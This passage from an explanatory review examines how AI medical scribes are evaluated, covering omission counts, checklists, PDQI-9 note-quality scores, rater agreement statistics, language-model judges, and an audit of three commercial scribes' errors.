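Clinicians who do edit can also miss errors or introduce new problems. O'Kane and colleagues cite a finding that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes from speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, but did not eliminate them. Edits sometimes make the wording worse. In *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) searched 66,297 pairs of draft and signed note sections for words that cast a patient in a bad light, such as "non-compliant". They found such language in 21.4%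 of the drafts and 24.0% of the signed versions. The software relied on a list of terms, but the increase is a problem for any method that treats the signed note as the correct answer.

Editing data can still help hospitals monitor a scribe over time. Taylor and colleagues recommend tracking both heavily edited and unedited notes, because a change in either could be an early warning. If the share of unedited notes doubled after a software update, the drafts might have improved, or doctors might have stopped checking them. To find out which, someone would need to compare a sample of the unedited notes with the recordings.

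## How are missing facts counted?

Sentence labels do not capture facts missing from the draft. Suppose the patient with the dry cough had also said that she was allergic to penicillin, and the scribe had omitted this. The draft would contain the same ten sentences, and its yield would still be 70%.

If the draft had included the allergy, deleting it would have lowered the yield from 73% to 70%, the same drop as deleting "No fever".

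Researchers have counted omissions by comparing drafts with a clinician's judgement, a checklist written in advance, a list of facts that a language model extracts from the transcript, or the sentences of the transcript.

### Asking a clinician what is missing

The simplest method is to have a clinician read the draft and list what is missing. Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, did this with two commercial AI scribes. They turned recordings of 11 real outpatient visits into scripts. A researcher read the patient's lines and a medical resident read the doctor's while the scribe listened. Two residents performed each script for each product, and the residents then checked the resulting 44 drafts for errors.

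They found 127 errors in 31 of the 44 drafts. Two reviewers sorted the errors into four classes, using a scheme that Hose and colleagues (2025), in *Development of a Preliminary Patient Safety Classification System for Generative AI*, designed for AI in healthcare generally:

| Class | Definition | Nearest example in the cough note | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Leaves out key information | The swollen ankles | 55 | 33 |
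| Addition | Adds inappropriate or irrelevant information | "Non-smoker" | 3 | 7 |
| Wrong output | Gives incorrect information | Losartan 15 mg | 4 | 6 |
| Irrelevant or misplaced text | Technically correct, but inappropriate in context | The second description of the cough | 4 | 15 |

Omissions made up 83% of product A's errors and 54% of product B's. Hose and colleagues report a scribe test with 66 errors over 11 visits, and 83% of the errors were omissions. Those figures match product A's exactly, so the two papers probably describe the same drafts and shouldn't count as separate evidence.

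In the pilot at the University of California, Davis, Taylor and colleagues asked physicians whether each draft omitted information "that you would have included in the note". The physicians reported omissions in 64 of 356 drafts (18%). Each physician was therefore judging omissions by their own note-writing habits.

It also relies on memory, which is why omissions may be the hardest errors to spot, according to Biro and colleagues. The physicians rated their drafts a median of 3.9 hours after the visit and had probably seen other patients in between. The true share of drafts with omissions at Davis may therefore have been higher than 18%.

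Listening to a recording helps clinicians remember a consultation, but they can still disagree about what a note omits. In the study by Moramarco and colleagues, five GPs listened to the same consultations and listed omissions. The agreement between their counts was only 0.37 on Krippendorff's alpha, compared with 0.54 for incorrect statements.

### Writing a checklist first

Savkov, Moramarco and colleagues (2022), in *Consultation Checklists*, tried to fix this by settling what the doctor and patient had discussed before anyone judged a draft. One clinician listens to the recording and lists every fact, however trivial. The clinician also grades each item as critical, non-critical or irrelevant. Other clinicians then mark each item as present in the draft or absent from it. The result is the draft's recall:

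recall = checklist items present in the draft ÷ all checklist items

Three clinicians used this method on 20 AI-generated notes from real consultations. Their agreement on whether individual items were present was 0.74. For a rough comparison with the earlier study, Savkov and colleagues also calculated agreement on the number of omissions per note. It was 0.97, compared with 0.37 in the earlier study. The checklist may not explain all of this very large difference, because the consultations and the number of raters were different, and these three clinicians had discussed their disagreements on practice notes beforehand.

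The drawback is that checklists are slow to write. A checklist for a ten-minute consultation had 56 items on average and took about an hour to write, but researchers can reuse it for every system that drafts a note from that consultation.

With a checklist, some of the disagreement also shifts to what the checklist should include. Two clinicians made separate checklists for the same ten consultations. About 94% of the first clinician's items appeared in the second's lists, but only 78% of the second's appeared in the first's. In one consultation about a swollen elbow, both recorded that the patient was allergic to peanuts, but one graded the allergy non-critical and the other irrelevant.

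### Having a language model write the list

Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues (2023), in *MED-OMIT*, used GPT-4 to list the facts in a conversation and then check which of them were missing from a summary of the patient's history. Each missing fact carried a penalty of 1 if it was critical, 0.5 if important and 0.1 otherwise.

The penalty could also depend on how much other evidence supported the same conclusion. GPT-4 listed possible diagnoses and, for each one, grouped the facts that supported or contradicted it for the same underlying reason. A fact in a group of four scored 1/4, while a fact alone in its group scored 1. The penalty for each missing fact was the larger of this score and its importance penalty, and the summary's score was the total of these penalties. A fact that seemed minor could therefore receive the full penalty if it was the only clue to a rare disease.

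In one example, a 49-year-old woman with heart failure complained of tiredness and dizziness. The summary left out five facts:

| Missing fact | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Her haemoglobin is low | 1 |
| Her heart function is slightly reduced | 0.5 |
| She has no breathlessness or trouble lying flat at night | 0.1 |
| She travelled to Vermont to explore the mountains | 0.1 |
| She ate two cheeseburgers at McDonald's on the trip | 0.1 |

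The total is 1.8. Most of it comes from the haemoglobin, which could well explain the tiredness. The ranking is mostly sensible, but many doctors would want a heart-failure patient's note to record that she isn't breathless, so 0.1 looks too low for leaving that out.

In 80% of cases, three doctors agreed with GPT-4 on whether a fact was missing, and in 89% they agreed on how important it was. These figures probably make the method look better than it is. The doctors saw GPT-4's answers to three of their four questions and only had to change the ones they disagreed with. They also judged facts from GPT-4's own list, so the test couldn't detect facts missing from that list.

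Studies also differ in how they count facts that a draft records only in part. MED-OMIT counts "severe pain" as omitted if the summary contains only "pain", and a checklist item counts as present only if the draft includes it in full. Other studies put partly recorded facts in a separate category.

### How the denominator changes the rate

Once researchers have counted the omissions, they can divide by several different totals. The cough note has one omission, the swollen ankles. Suppose a checklist for the visit would contain 13 facts and the transcript has 60 sentences:

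| Question | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| What share of notes contain an omission? | 1 of 1 | 100% |
| What share of factual errors are omissions? | 1 of 3 | 33% |
| What share of the facts are missing? | 1 of 13 | 8% |
| What share of transcript sentences did the note wrongly leave out? | 1 of 60 | 2% |

All four rates are correct. The last one tends to be low because much of any conversation is greetings, repetition and small talk that nobody would expect in a note. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that Asgari and colleagues used transcript sentences as the denominator and found a rate of 3.45%.

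The ratings from Davis show the same effect in real data. Physicians found omissions in 18% of drafts, but the 64 omissions made up 45% of the 142 errors they reported.

A share of errors is the least useful of these figures for comparing products, because it also depends on how many other errors each product makes. Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, played recordings of 14 simulated visits to four commercial scribes and a free one. They then checked the notes against lists of key elements that two clinical experts had written for each visit. On average, 76.3% of the errors were omissions. The right-hand column below is a new calculation from the published averages for each platform:

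| Platform | Key elements omitted | Omissions as a share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| A | 13.3% | 80% |
| B | 17.9% | 77% |
| C | 17.3% | 78% |
| D | 18.7% | 80% |
| E (free) | 34.1% | 74% |

Platform E left out more than two and a half times as many key elements as platform A, but omissions were a smaller share of its errors because it also got more elements wrong. A hospital that compared platforms only by this share (the right-hand column) would choose the worst product.

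The gap between the two products that Biro and colleagues tested has a similar explanation. Product B averaged fewer omissions per draft than product A (1.5 compared with 2.5), but it also made 28 errors of other kinds, compared with A's 11. Even if B had left out as much as A, omissions would have been only 66% of its errors.

### Why the audits disagree

How raters look for omissions affects the raw count. The residents who listed errors freely found an average of two omissions per draft. Anderson and colleagues, who used a checklist, found about 16 errors per note, which implies roughly 12 omissions. The products and visits also differed, so the checklist may not explain the whole difference. But the published averages suggest that each visit had around 60 key elements, and a rater who checks them one by one will find omissions that someone relying on memory would miss or not think worth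 reporting.

An older study that used a checklist found even more. Kernberg, Gold and Mohan (2024), in *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings*, gave ChatGPT-4 the transcripts of 14 simulated visits and had it write three notes for each. They counted an average of 23.6 errors per case, of which 86.3% were omissions. One note did not record that a patient with pneumonia needed to go into hospital.

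These results are weak evidence about current products, because the model is now several generations old and was told only to write a SOAP note, with no guidance on what to include. A more lasting finding is that the omissions were unpredictable. Only 53% of the key elements were correct in all three versions of a note, while nearly 30% were correct in one or two. The model could evidently record those facts but did not do so in every attempt.

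Anderson and colleagues used the same simulated visits and lists of key elements as Kernberg and colleagues, and two researchers worked on both studies, so the figures of 76% and 86% are not fully independent evidence that most errors are omissions. A detailed list also gives a scribe dozens of chances to leave something out, so a high share of omissions is partly a product of the method.

Omissions are not always the most common type of error. *Exploring Ambient Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Learning and Feedback* (2026) tested AI notes for handing patients over from the operating room to intensive care. Wrong output was the most common type among the 18 errors in five drafts. In *One note in three*, omissions made up only 23.1% of the errors in notes from three commercial scribes, but they affected 15.4% of the notes, close to the 18% at Davis.

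Whether a missing fact counts as an omission also depends on the source that raters compare the note with. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, Menz, Scarfo and colleagues (2026) had pharmacists wear camera glasses while taking simulated medication histories, then compared the AI system's notes with references that pharmacists had prepared. The system left out 358 of 2,160 pieces of information when it received only audio, but 10 when it also received video.

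Most of the difference was in drug names, strengths and forms, which were visible on the packaging. A rater working from the transcript would probably not have counted many of the 358 as omissions, because nobody had read the labels aloud. The comparison favours video somewhat, since every patient had the packages to hand and the researchers had tuned the system on video. Still, a scribe may include everything relevant from the transcript and leave the doctor with a great deal to add.

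### When leaving something out is good summarising

Whether a fact belongs in the note depends on the patient's problem. Schumacher and colleagues give the example of a patient's love of iceberg lettuce, which is irrelevant unless the doctor suspects a *Listeria* infection. A trip to Vermont would matter if the doctor suspected Lyme disease.

Recall calculated over a full checklist counts every item equally. Suppose a checklist has 30 critical items, 12 non-critical ones and 8 irrelevant ones. A draft that leaves out only the irrelevant items has a recall of 84%, while a draft that leaves out only three critical items scores 94%. If recall covers only the critical items, the first draft scores 100% and the second 90%. Savkov and colleagues also allow for this calculation, which is more useful for judging safety.

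Notes written by doctors would also do badly on a strict count. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a companion to their audit, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with the transcripts. Every note differed from its transcript in some way they considered material.

Fifty-three of these notes came from the mock consultations that Moramarco and colleagues used. The GPs in that study listed an average of 3.9 omissions in each doctor's note, whereas Fox and colleagues found nearly 11 missing facts per note. The two studies may not have covered exactly the same parts of the notes, but a roughly threefold difference on the same consultations suggests that the count depends heavily on how strictly reviewers search for omissions. The higher count probably doesn't mean that experienced doctors routinely make 11 mistakes of omission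 per note.

### Separating major from minor omissions

Most studies deal with this by grading errors. Two clinicians on Anderson and colleagues' team scored the potential harm of each error from 0 to 4. Thirteen errors could have led to severe harm or death, and nine of those involved omissions. In one case, two of the five platforms left out a pregnant patient's allergy to aspirin, a drug doctors often recommend to pregnant women at risk of pre-eclampsia.

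At Davis, where physicians graded errors from 0 to 5, omissions were more common than hallucinations but less often serious. Seven of the 64 omissions scored 4 or 5, compared with nine of the 41 hallucinations. The physicians gave a 1 to the omission of a supplement and a 5 to the omission of a CT scan that the clinician had discussed. In the scribe test by Hose and colleagues, 55% of the errors were rated low in clinical significance, 45% moderate and none high.

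The three clinicians who used checklists agreed more on whether something was in a note (agreement of 0.74) than on how important the statements in the notes were (0.52).

Language models have the same difficulty. When Fox and colleagues had two models grade facts without written rules, the models' agreement was barely better than chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.18). With written rules, two models reached 0.66, but the researchers had also changed one of the models and the set of facts, so the rules may not explain the whole improvement. Even so, a count of "critical omissions" means little without a published definition of "critical".

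### Can AI judges find omissions?

Checklists are slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use a language model as a judge to read the transcript and the note and report any problems. Fox and colleagues, from the AI evaluation company Composo, tested how well such judges find omissions. They prepared pairs of notes that were identical except for one planted error. The flawed note lacked a fact in 293 pairs and contained an added or altered fact in 202.

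The researchers tried eight versions of a simple judge, which differed in whether they checked only that the note's statements were true or also looked for missing information, whether they gave a verdict or a score, and whether they were asked once or eight times. A judge was right when it rated the flawed note below its twin, so guessing would get half the pairs right. With ties counted as half, the judges got 79% to 94% right when the error was an added or altered fact, but only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing.

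In practice, a judge is given one note, without a complete version to compare it with. The version of the judge that caught the most omissions flagged 42% of the notes with a missing fact, but it also flagged 32% of the complete notes. Anyone who relied on it would waste a lot of time checking complete notes and still miss most of the omissions.

The judge probably misses omissions because they leave it no sentence to check. Explicit instructions to report omissions helped another judge only a little. It caught 26% of them instead of 13%, and it still flagged 12% of the complete notes.

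Judges did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, much as a person with a checklist does. Fox and colleagues tested two ways of doing this:

| Method | Notes with any omission flagged | Notes with a critical omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate steps; flags a note only if a critical fact is absent | 24.6% | 39.7% | 2.7% |
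| One request, with more computation for reasoning | 36.9% | 58.9% | 6.2% |

The first method identifies the missing fact, so a doctor knows what to look for. The second gives only a score but costs about five cents per note, roughly a tenth as much as the first. Even the second method missed about two in five critical omissions.

The test may favour these methods because the researchers built the flawed notes from lists of facts, which the methods also use. In a further check, a physician reviewed ten notes on which the step-by-step method and the best simple judge disagreed. The physician didn't know which verdict came from which judge and agreed with the step-by-step method every time, but was one of the paper's authors.

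The one-request method caught 4 of the 57 cases in which a note had stated a fact twice and the researchers removed only one mention. The other method caught none. These failures are less serious than they look, because a doctor who reads the whole note can still find the fact.

Human reviewers may not find omissions especially hard to notice. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. The physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, but they caught only a quarter to a third of either kind.

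## What do scores for the whole note show?

A draft can contain every relevant fact and still be hard to use, for instance if a page of trivial detail buries the diagnosis. In many studies, raters therefore score the whole note, often with a version of the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument, or PDQI-9. Its developers tested it on notes written by hospital doctors, years before AI scribes existed. The rater scores nine qualities from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely") and adds the scores, for a total from 9 to 45.

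Researchers who evaluate AI scribes usually change the list. Two prominent examples are a study that Ashok Reddy and colleagues at the Veterans Health Administration published in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in April 2026, and Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*. They used these items:

| Quality | What an ideal note does | Original | Reddy | Palm |
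|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up-to-date | Includes the latest results and recommendations | Yes | No | No |
| Accurate | Contains nothing incorrect | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Thorough | Covers every issue that matters to the patient | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Useful | Gives relevant information or analysis | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Organised | Helps the reader follow the patient's course | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Comprehensible | Is clear and unambiguous | Yes | Yes | Yes |
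| Succinct | Is brief and doesn't repeat itself | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Synthesised | Reflects an understanding of the patient and a plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Internally consistent | Doesn't contradict itself | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Free from hallucination | Contains nothing made up | No | Yes | Yes or no only |
| Free from bias, or fair | Shows no prejudice | No | Yes | Yes |
| Appropriate for the specialty | Reads like a typical note in that field | No | No | Yes |

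The ten-item version comes from Aaron Tierney and colleagues, according to *Ambient AI Scribing Support* (2024). *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, a study of veterans' clinics, dropped the item "useful" because its definition was too ambiguous to apply.

A total therefore means little without its maximum. A score of 37 is 82% of the maximum on the original scale and 74% on the ten-item version, but 93% on an eight-item version with a maximum of 40. The minimum varies too. Ten items scored from 1 to 5 total at least 10, but *Ambient Scribe Technology in Simulated Patient Encounters Across Specialties* scored each item from 0.

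### Eleven scribes and five recorded visits

Reddy and colleagues recorded five simulated primary-care visits, with trained actors as patients. Eleven AI scribes and 18 clinicians, including physicians, pharmacists and nurse care managers, wrote notes from the recordings, and 30 raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them, according to the University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). NEJM Clinician reported that each visit had three human notes and 11 AI notes, and that six raters scored each note.

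The human notes scored higher on average in all five visits. These are the averages out of 50, from Awesome Capital's *Physicians Beat AI Scribes on Clinical Note Quality, Study Shows* (2026), a reposted news report:

| Visit | Recording | Human | AI | Gap | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back pain | Background noise | 43.8 | 20.3 | 23.5 | Yes (P ≤ 0.001) |
| Chest pain | Patient and clinician masked | 42.2 | 34.8 | 7.4 | Yes (P ≤ 0.05) |
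| Heart failure | No problem reported | 38.4 | 32.8 | 5.6 | Yes (P ≤ 0.05) |
| Pharmacy consultation | Patient with an accent | 39.6 | 36.3 | 3.3 | No |
| New patient | Both speakers with accents | 41.8 | 38.7 | 3.1 | No |

The back-pain visit accounts for much of the average gap, which is 8.6 points over all five visits but 4.9 without it. A score of 20.3 means that the AI notes averaged only about 2 out of 5 per item. Some scribes may still have done well, because the average would have been about the same if three had scored 40 and the other eight 13. The researchers' contracts with the vendors prevented them from interpreting results for individual products.

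The heart-failure visit is the best test of clear audio because it is the only one without noise, masks or accents. The human notes still scored 5.6 points higher. But this was one conversation, with three human notes for comparison, and the P value is less convincing because the researchers made five such comparisons. Clear audio probably narrows the gap a great deal but doesn't close it.

The two visits with accented speech had the smallest gaps and the highest AI scores of the five, a better result than the press coverage suggested. Rebecca Andrews, a physician at UConn Health who was not involved in the study, told TechTarget, in *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows*, that scribes could worsen disparities in care because they suit only some patients. She may be right, but these scores are poor evidence for her claim. Each visit also had a different medical problem,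 so the study can't separate the effect of an accent from the difficulty of the case.

Across all the visits, the AI notes scored lower than the human notes on every quality. HealthDay's *ACP lower quality scores seen for AI versus human generated visit notes* (2026) reports the largest deficits in thoroughness (1.23 points), organisation (1.06) and usefulness (1.03). These figures include the noisy visit, which accounts for more than half of the average deficit if the researchers gave each visit equal weight.

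The AI notes also scored 0.7 points lower on freedom from bias. They may have contained more prejudiced language, but raters annoyed by a bad note may also mark it down on qualities that have little to do with its faults.

### A near tie on Suki's product

Palm and colleagues found much closer scores when they tested Suki's scribe in a study affiliated with the company. They took 97 recordings of real outpatient visits in five specialties. For each visit, Suki's software wrote one note, and a physician who had not been there wrote another from the same recording. Two clinicians from the relevant specialty then scored both notes, for a total of 388 reviews of 194 notes.

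The physicians' notes averaged 4.25 out of 5 per item and the AI notes 4.20, a difference of half a point out of 50 across the ten items. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but few doctors would notice it.

The average gap is small because larger differences on individual qualities cancel out. The AI notes scored 0.43 points higher on thoroughness and 0.67 lower on succinctness. Without succinctness, they averaged slightly higher than the physicians' notes, at 4.25 compared with 4.23. Reviewers preferred the AI note more often than the physician's (47% compared with 39%), despite its lower average score. They evidently gave some qualities more weight than others, whereas the average weights them all equally.

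Reviewers marked hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes (p = 0.01). The physicians may have made some things up, or only written things that another physician couldn't find in the recording. Reviewers could answer only yes or no, so a note with one harmless guess counts the same as a note with five invented diagnoses.

### Why the two studies give such different impressions

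A third comparison helps to explain the difference. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, the AI notes beat the clinicians' own notes from the same appointments, with 37.1 out of 40 compared with 34.6. The table shows the average AI score minus the average human score in each study:

| Quality | Reddy: simulated visits | Palm: physicians writing from recordings | Clinicians' notes from real appointments |
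|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | −1.23 | +0.43 | +0.61 |
| Organised | −1.06 | +0.18 | +0.78 |
| Useful | −1.03 | +0.02 | +0.28 |
| Accurate | Lower | −0.15 | −0.17 |

Thoroughness is the AI notes' worst quality in the first column and one of their best in the other two. This is partly because busy clinicians leave things out of their notes, so a scribe that records nearly everything looks thorough by comparison. The clinicians who wrote the comparison notes in Reddy and colleagues' study weren't under that pressure. Accuracy is the only quality in the table on which the human notes scored higher in all three studies, although the difference in the third is tiny and based on 18 pairs.

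Scores also depend on who wrote the comparison notes. Palm and colleagues had one physician write all the comparison notes in each specialty. Both reviewers in obstetrics and gynaecology strongly preferred the physician's notes, one of them in 88% of visits, while one cardiology reviewer preferred the AI's in 70%. Suki's scribe may be worse at obstetrics, or the obstetrician may have written unusually good notes.

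The recordings also differed, as Reddy and colleagues deliberately included difficult audio, while Palm and colleagues excluded recordings too poor to transcribe. Palm and colleagues also ruled out recordings with identifying details, and only 126 of the 930 visits they screened met all their criteria. But audio can't fully explain the difference in results, because the gap on the clear heart-failure recording was about ten times the gap Palm and colleagues found.

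Palm and colleagues also tested one product, while Reddy and colleagues averaged the scores of 11. Scores differ between products. The review *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a trial in which 18 emergency physicians used two leading scribes, which scored 39 and 36.5 on a modified PDQI-9. A good scribe in the veterans' study could have matched the clinicians, but the average would not show it to anyone outside the research team.

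The two studies' raters are harder to compare. Both studies hid the source of the notes, but Palm and colleagues' reviewers saw the notes labelled "Model 1" and "Model 2", and the AI seems to have been Model 1 throughout. A reviewer who liked Model 1's notes for the first few visits might have favoured Model 1 on the rest.

Scores from a scribe's own users are weaker evidence. In Engan, Landstad and colleagues' *AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation* (2026), 31 Norwegian physicians and psychologists volunteered to use a scribe for a month and rated an AI note 4.3 out of 5 on average. They gave thoroughness the lowest score, 3.9. They knew that AI had written the note, and the study had no human notes for comparison.

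### Would another rater give the same score?

Raters agreed well in the original test of PDQI-9. Seven directors of physician training programmes and 24 other physicians scored nine hospital notes, and the intraclass correlation was 0.83. This measure is close to 1 when differences in scores come mostly from the notes rather than the raters. But nine notes is a very small sample for an instrument now used for many kinds of consultation.

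It did much worse in a study of human scribes at a Melbourne emergency department, published in 2017. Two staff members scored each of about 220 notes, and their totals were almost unrelated (correlation 0.07). One note got 18 out of 45 from the first rater and 41 from the second. One rater gave every note a 4 for accuracy, reasoning that nobody could judge accuracy without having been at the consultation.

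A low correlation can arise because all the notes are about equally good, and most of the scores were high. But the researchers chose four notes to represent good and poor quality and had all nine raters score them, and the average scores of the four notes did not differ significantly. Some raters were much stricter than others.

Better preparation might have helped. The Melbourne raters had no training and spent two to four minutes on each note, whereas raters in the original test took seven to ten minutes and could see the patient's full history. In *Medical scribes*, another study of human scribes, an internist and a resident practised on 20 notes and discussed their scores.

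The Melbourne raters also tended to score a note similarly on all nine items. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the items on a questionnaire vary together, was 0.93. The total score therefore mostly reflects a rater's general impression of the note rather than nine separate measurements, and the raters' impressions agreed little with one another.

Palm and colleagues reported far better agreement, but they used a more forgiving statistic called r<sub>WG</sub>:

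r<sub>WG</sub> = 1 − (variance of the raters' scores ÷ variance expected from random scoring)

On a five-point scale, random scoring has a variance of 2. If two raters give a note 4 and 5, their variance is 0.5, so r<sub>WG</sub> is 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75, which Palm and colleagues count as high. If one rater scores four notes 4, 5, 4, 5 and the other scores them 5, 4, 5, 4, r<sub>WG</sub> is still 0.75 for every note, even though the raters disagree about which notes are better. A high r<sub>WG</sub> therefore shows that the raters' scores are close together, but it doesn't show that the raters can tell good notes from bad ones.

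Changing the scale can create agreement in the same way. Those two raters never give the same score on the five-point scale. If a researcher merges 4 and 5 into one category, "good", the raters agree every time, but only because the scale no longer records their disagreement.

The same scores can look reliable by one statistic and unreliable by another. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) adapted PDQI-9 for AI summaries of patients' notes. For its accuracy item, the intraclass correlation among five raters was 0.79, which looks good, but Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.39, far below the usual minimum. The 0.79 probably applies to the five raters' average score, which is more reliable than any one rater's. If so, the standard formula gives a reliability of about 0.43 for a single rater, close to the alpha.

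Reddy and colleagues' largest gaps are worth taking seriously despite the Melbourne result. Six raters scored each note, which limited the influence of any one strict rater, and random disagreement is unlikely to produce a gap of 23.5 points. It could more easily produce a gap of three points.

Suki has since criticized the instrument. *One score, nine dimensions, zero signal*, a web page for a white paper by Gupta, describes a test on 84 paired notes in four specialties. Raters couldn't agree on what counted as a hallucination, and their accuracy scores were also unreliable. In the earlier study of Suki's product, agreement on hallucinations had been 0.94 by r<sub>WG</sub>. Suki has a commercial interest in this criticism because it is exploring its own rubric, as Fierce Healthcare reported in *As AI scribe adoption grows, researchers at Suki challenge the industry's quality playbook*. But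 the criticism fits the independent evidence from Melbourne.

### How a dangerous note can score well

Even if raters were perfectly consistent, the total would still be a problem because it gives every quality the same weight. Suppose the patient with the dry cough says she is allergic to penicillin, and the scribe writes "No known drug allergies" in an otherwise excellent note. On the ten-item version, a rater who spots the error could give the note the lowest mark for both accuracy and hallucination. The note loses eight points but still scores 42 out of 50, which is more than the human notes averaged in three of Reddy and colleagues' five visits.

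A second note records the allergy correctly but rambles. The rater gives it 3 for usefulness, organisation, comprehensibility, succinctness and synthesis, and 5 for everything else, for a total of 40. The first note has a higher total, even though it could lead to a prescription for penicillin.

Scribes are prone to writing good prose with wrong facts. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *An evaluation framework for ambient digital scribing tools in clinical applications*, propose combining several kinds of test instead of relying on human scores alone. They tried their framework on a scribe they had built, using recordings of 40 real visits. Its notes were fluent and clear but weaker on factual accuracy and on new medications.

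Tierney, whose team devised the ten-item version, and his colleague Kristine Lee wrote a commentary on the veterans' study. Awesome Capital reported that they called for future evaluations to define how much each quality matters. Weighting would help in the allergy example. If accuracy and hallucination counted double, the dangerous note would score 44 out of 60 and the rambling one 50. But weighting works only if the rater notices the error, because a rater who misses it has no reason to give the dangerous note less than full marks.

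## How much does the error count depend on the rater and the instructions?

Raters who check the same note against the same recording often report different errors. In the study by Moramarco and colleagues, agreement between the five GPs (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.54 for incorrect statements and 0.37 for omissions. Both figures are below the usual minimum of 0.667.

These alphas compare only how many errors each GP counted. Two GPs would agree perfectly if one reported only the wrong dose in the cough note and the other only the invented "Non-smoker". Moramarco and colleagues therefore also compared the words the GPs entered in their error tables. The overlap was 0.43 for incorrect statements and 0.27 for omissions, where 1 would mean identical entries. If two GPs each entered 20 words, an overlap of 0.43 would mean eight or nine words in common. The figure for omissions is probably too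 low, because the GPs copied incorrect statements from the draft but described missing facts in their own words.

The GPs disagreed even though a senior clinician had taken each of them through a practice note and the researchers watched them work in weekly sessions. Averaging five people's counts smooths out some of the differences, but many studies have only one or two raters per note.

The senior clinician, one of the study's authors, also rechecked two of the consulting doctors' notes. In the first, he agreed with the GPs that the doctor was wrong to say the patient's wife and children were all vomiting. He also agreed that the doctor was wrong to describe the patient's own vomit as "mainly bilious". The patient never said this, though some doctors use the word out of habit when vomit shows no warning signs.

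In the second note, he found nothing wrong and accepted the inferred conditions that the GPs had marked as errors. The study's definition of an incorrect statement doesn't settle whether an unspoken diagnosis counts as one. Two notes out of 57 are too few to show how many of the GPs' other entries were reasonable inferences.

Krishna and colleagues published no agreement figure for their sentence labels, so we don't know how much their yields would change with different raters. The ranking of their three systems is more secure than the yields, because raters judged all three notes for a conversation together and blind. A harsh rater would probably have been harsh on all three.

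Small differences between the systems are less reliable. Among readable, non-repeated sentences, 86.8% of T5's were true, compared with 86.3% of the pointer-generator's. The difference would have disappeared if raters had rejected six more of T5's roughly 1,070 such sentences, perhaps because they objected to inferring heart disease from digoxin.

### An audit with AI reviewers

The effect of instructions is hard to test with human raters, because people who have judged a note once will remember it when they judge it again under new rules. An AI model can start afresh each time, and Fox and colleagues made use of this in their audit of three commercial scribes, published in August 2026. They were not testing their own product, but their AI evaluation company, Composo, could benefit if hospitals decide that scribes need more evaluation.

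The audit covered 142 consultations, made up of the 57 mock consultations that the five GPs had rated, 45 simulated American visits and 40 scenarios that the researchers wrote. Scribes B and C processed recordings and produced one note per consultation. Scribe A processed transcripts and produced two notes per consultation, in different formats. One consultation had a note only from scribe C, so the total was 565 notes.

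Claude Opus 5, a model from Anthropic, read every note 12 times. In each of the first 11 readings it looked for a different kind of error, such as a wrong dose, and in the last it looked for any other errors. It flagged 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to review.

A panel of AI reviewers then tried to refute each of the 5,898 alleged errors. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 separately read the full note and transcript, and each rejected an alleged error if it could defend what the scribe had written. The two models agreed in upholding 423. They disagreed about another 812, and a third model, GPT-5.4, upheld 195 of those. This left 618 errors, about a tenth of those reviewed.

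The two main reviewers gave the same verdict 86% of the time, but because both rejected most accusations, Cohen's kappa was only 0.44.

At least one upheld error appeared in 177 of the 565 notes, or 31.3%. That rate depends heavily on which consultations the researchers chose, since it was 43% for the British mock consultations, 28% for the American visits and 17% for the scenarios the researchers wrote themselves. The audit included no notes by clinicians, so it can't show whether the scribes did better or worse than doctors would have.

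The total of 618 counts some errors more than once, because several passes could find the same mistake. When Fox and colleagues used a model to group findings that a single correction would fix, about 265 distinct errors remained. A cruder method based on similar wording gave between 352 and 529 distinct errors. The double counting does not affect the share of notes with an error.

### What the scribes got wrong

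The six largest groups of errors were:

| Kind of error | Findings | Consultations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergies or medication missing or wrong | 111 | 33 | The doctor allowed up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, but the note gave the dose as 500 mg |
| Invented name or sex | 93 | 34 | A patient whose name was inaudible became "Gemzar", a chemotherapy brand |
| Diagnosis left out | 53 | 22 | The doctor suggested gastroenteritis, but the note contained only the advice |
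| Invented date | 44 | 17 | Pain that "started yesterday" began on August 9, 2026 |
| Patient's account recorded as an examination | 42 | 10 | The note of a telephone consultation included examination findings |
| Planned test recorded as done | 32 | 11 | The note recorded a heart tracing that the patient still had to book |

In one consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, and the scribe recorded an allergy to aspirin. That could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. In another, the doctor suggested a thumb splint, then immediately took it back and chose a wrist brace, but two of the scribes recorded the thumb splint as applied. Fox and colleagues could not fit the splint error into any category from earlier studies, although it came from only one consultation.

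Some of these errors would be less common in a hospital where the scribe has access to the patient's record. None of the three products received a name, sex or date of birth. Invented dates are less clearly errors, because a scribe in a clinic has the current date and can reasonably infer what "yesterday" means. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the share of notes with an error from 31.3% to 24.8%.

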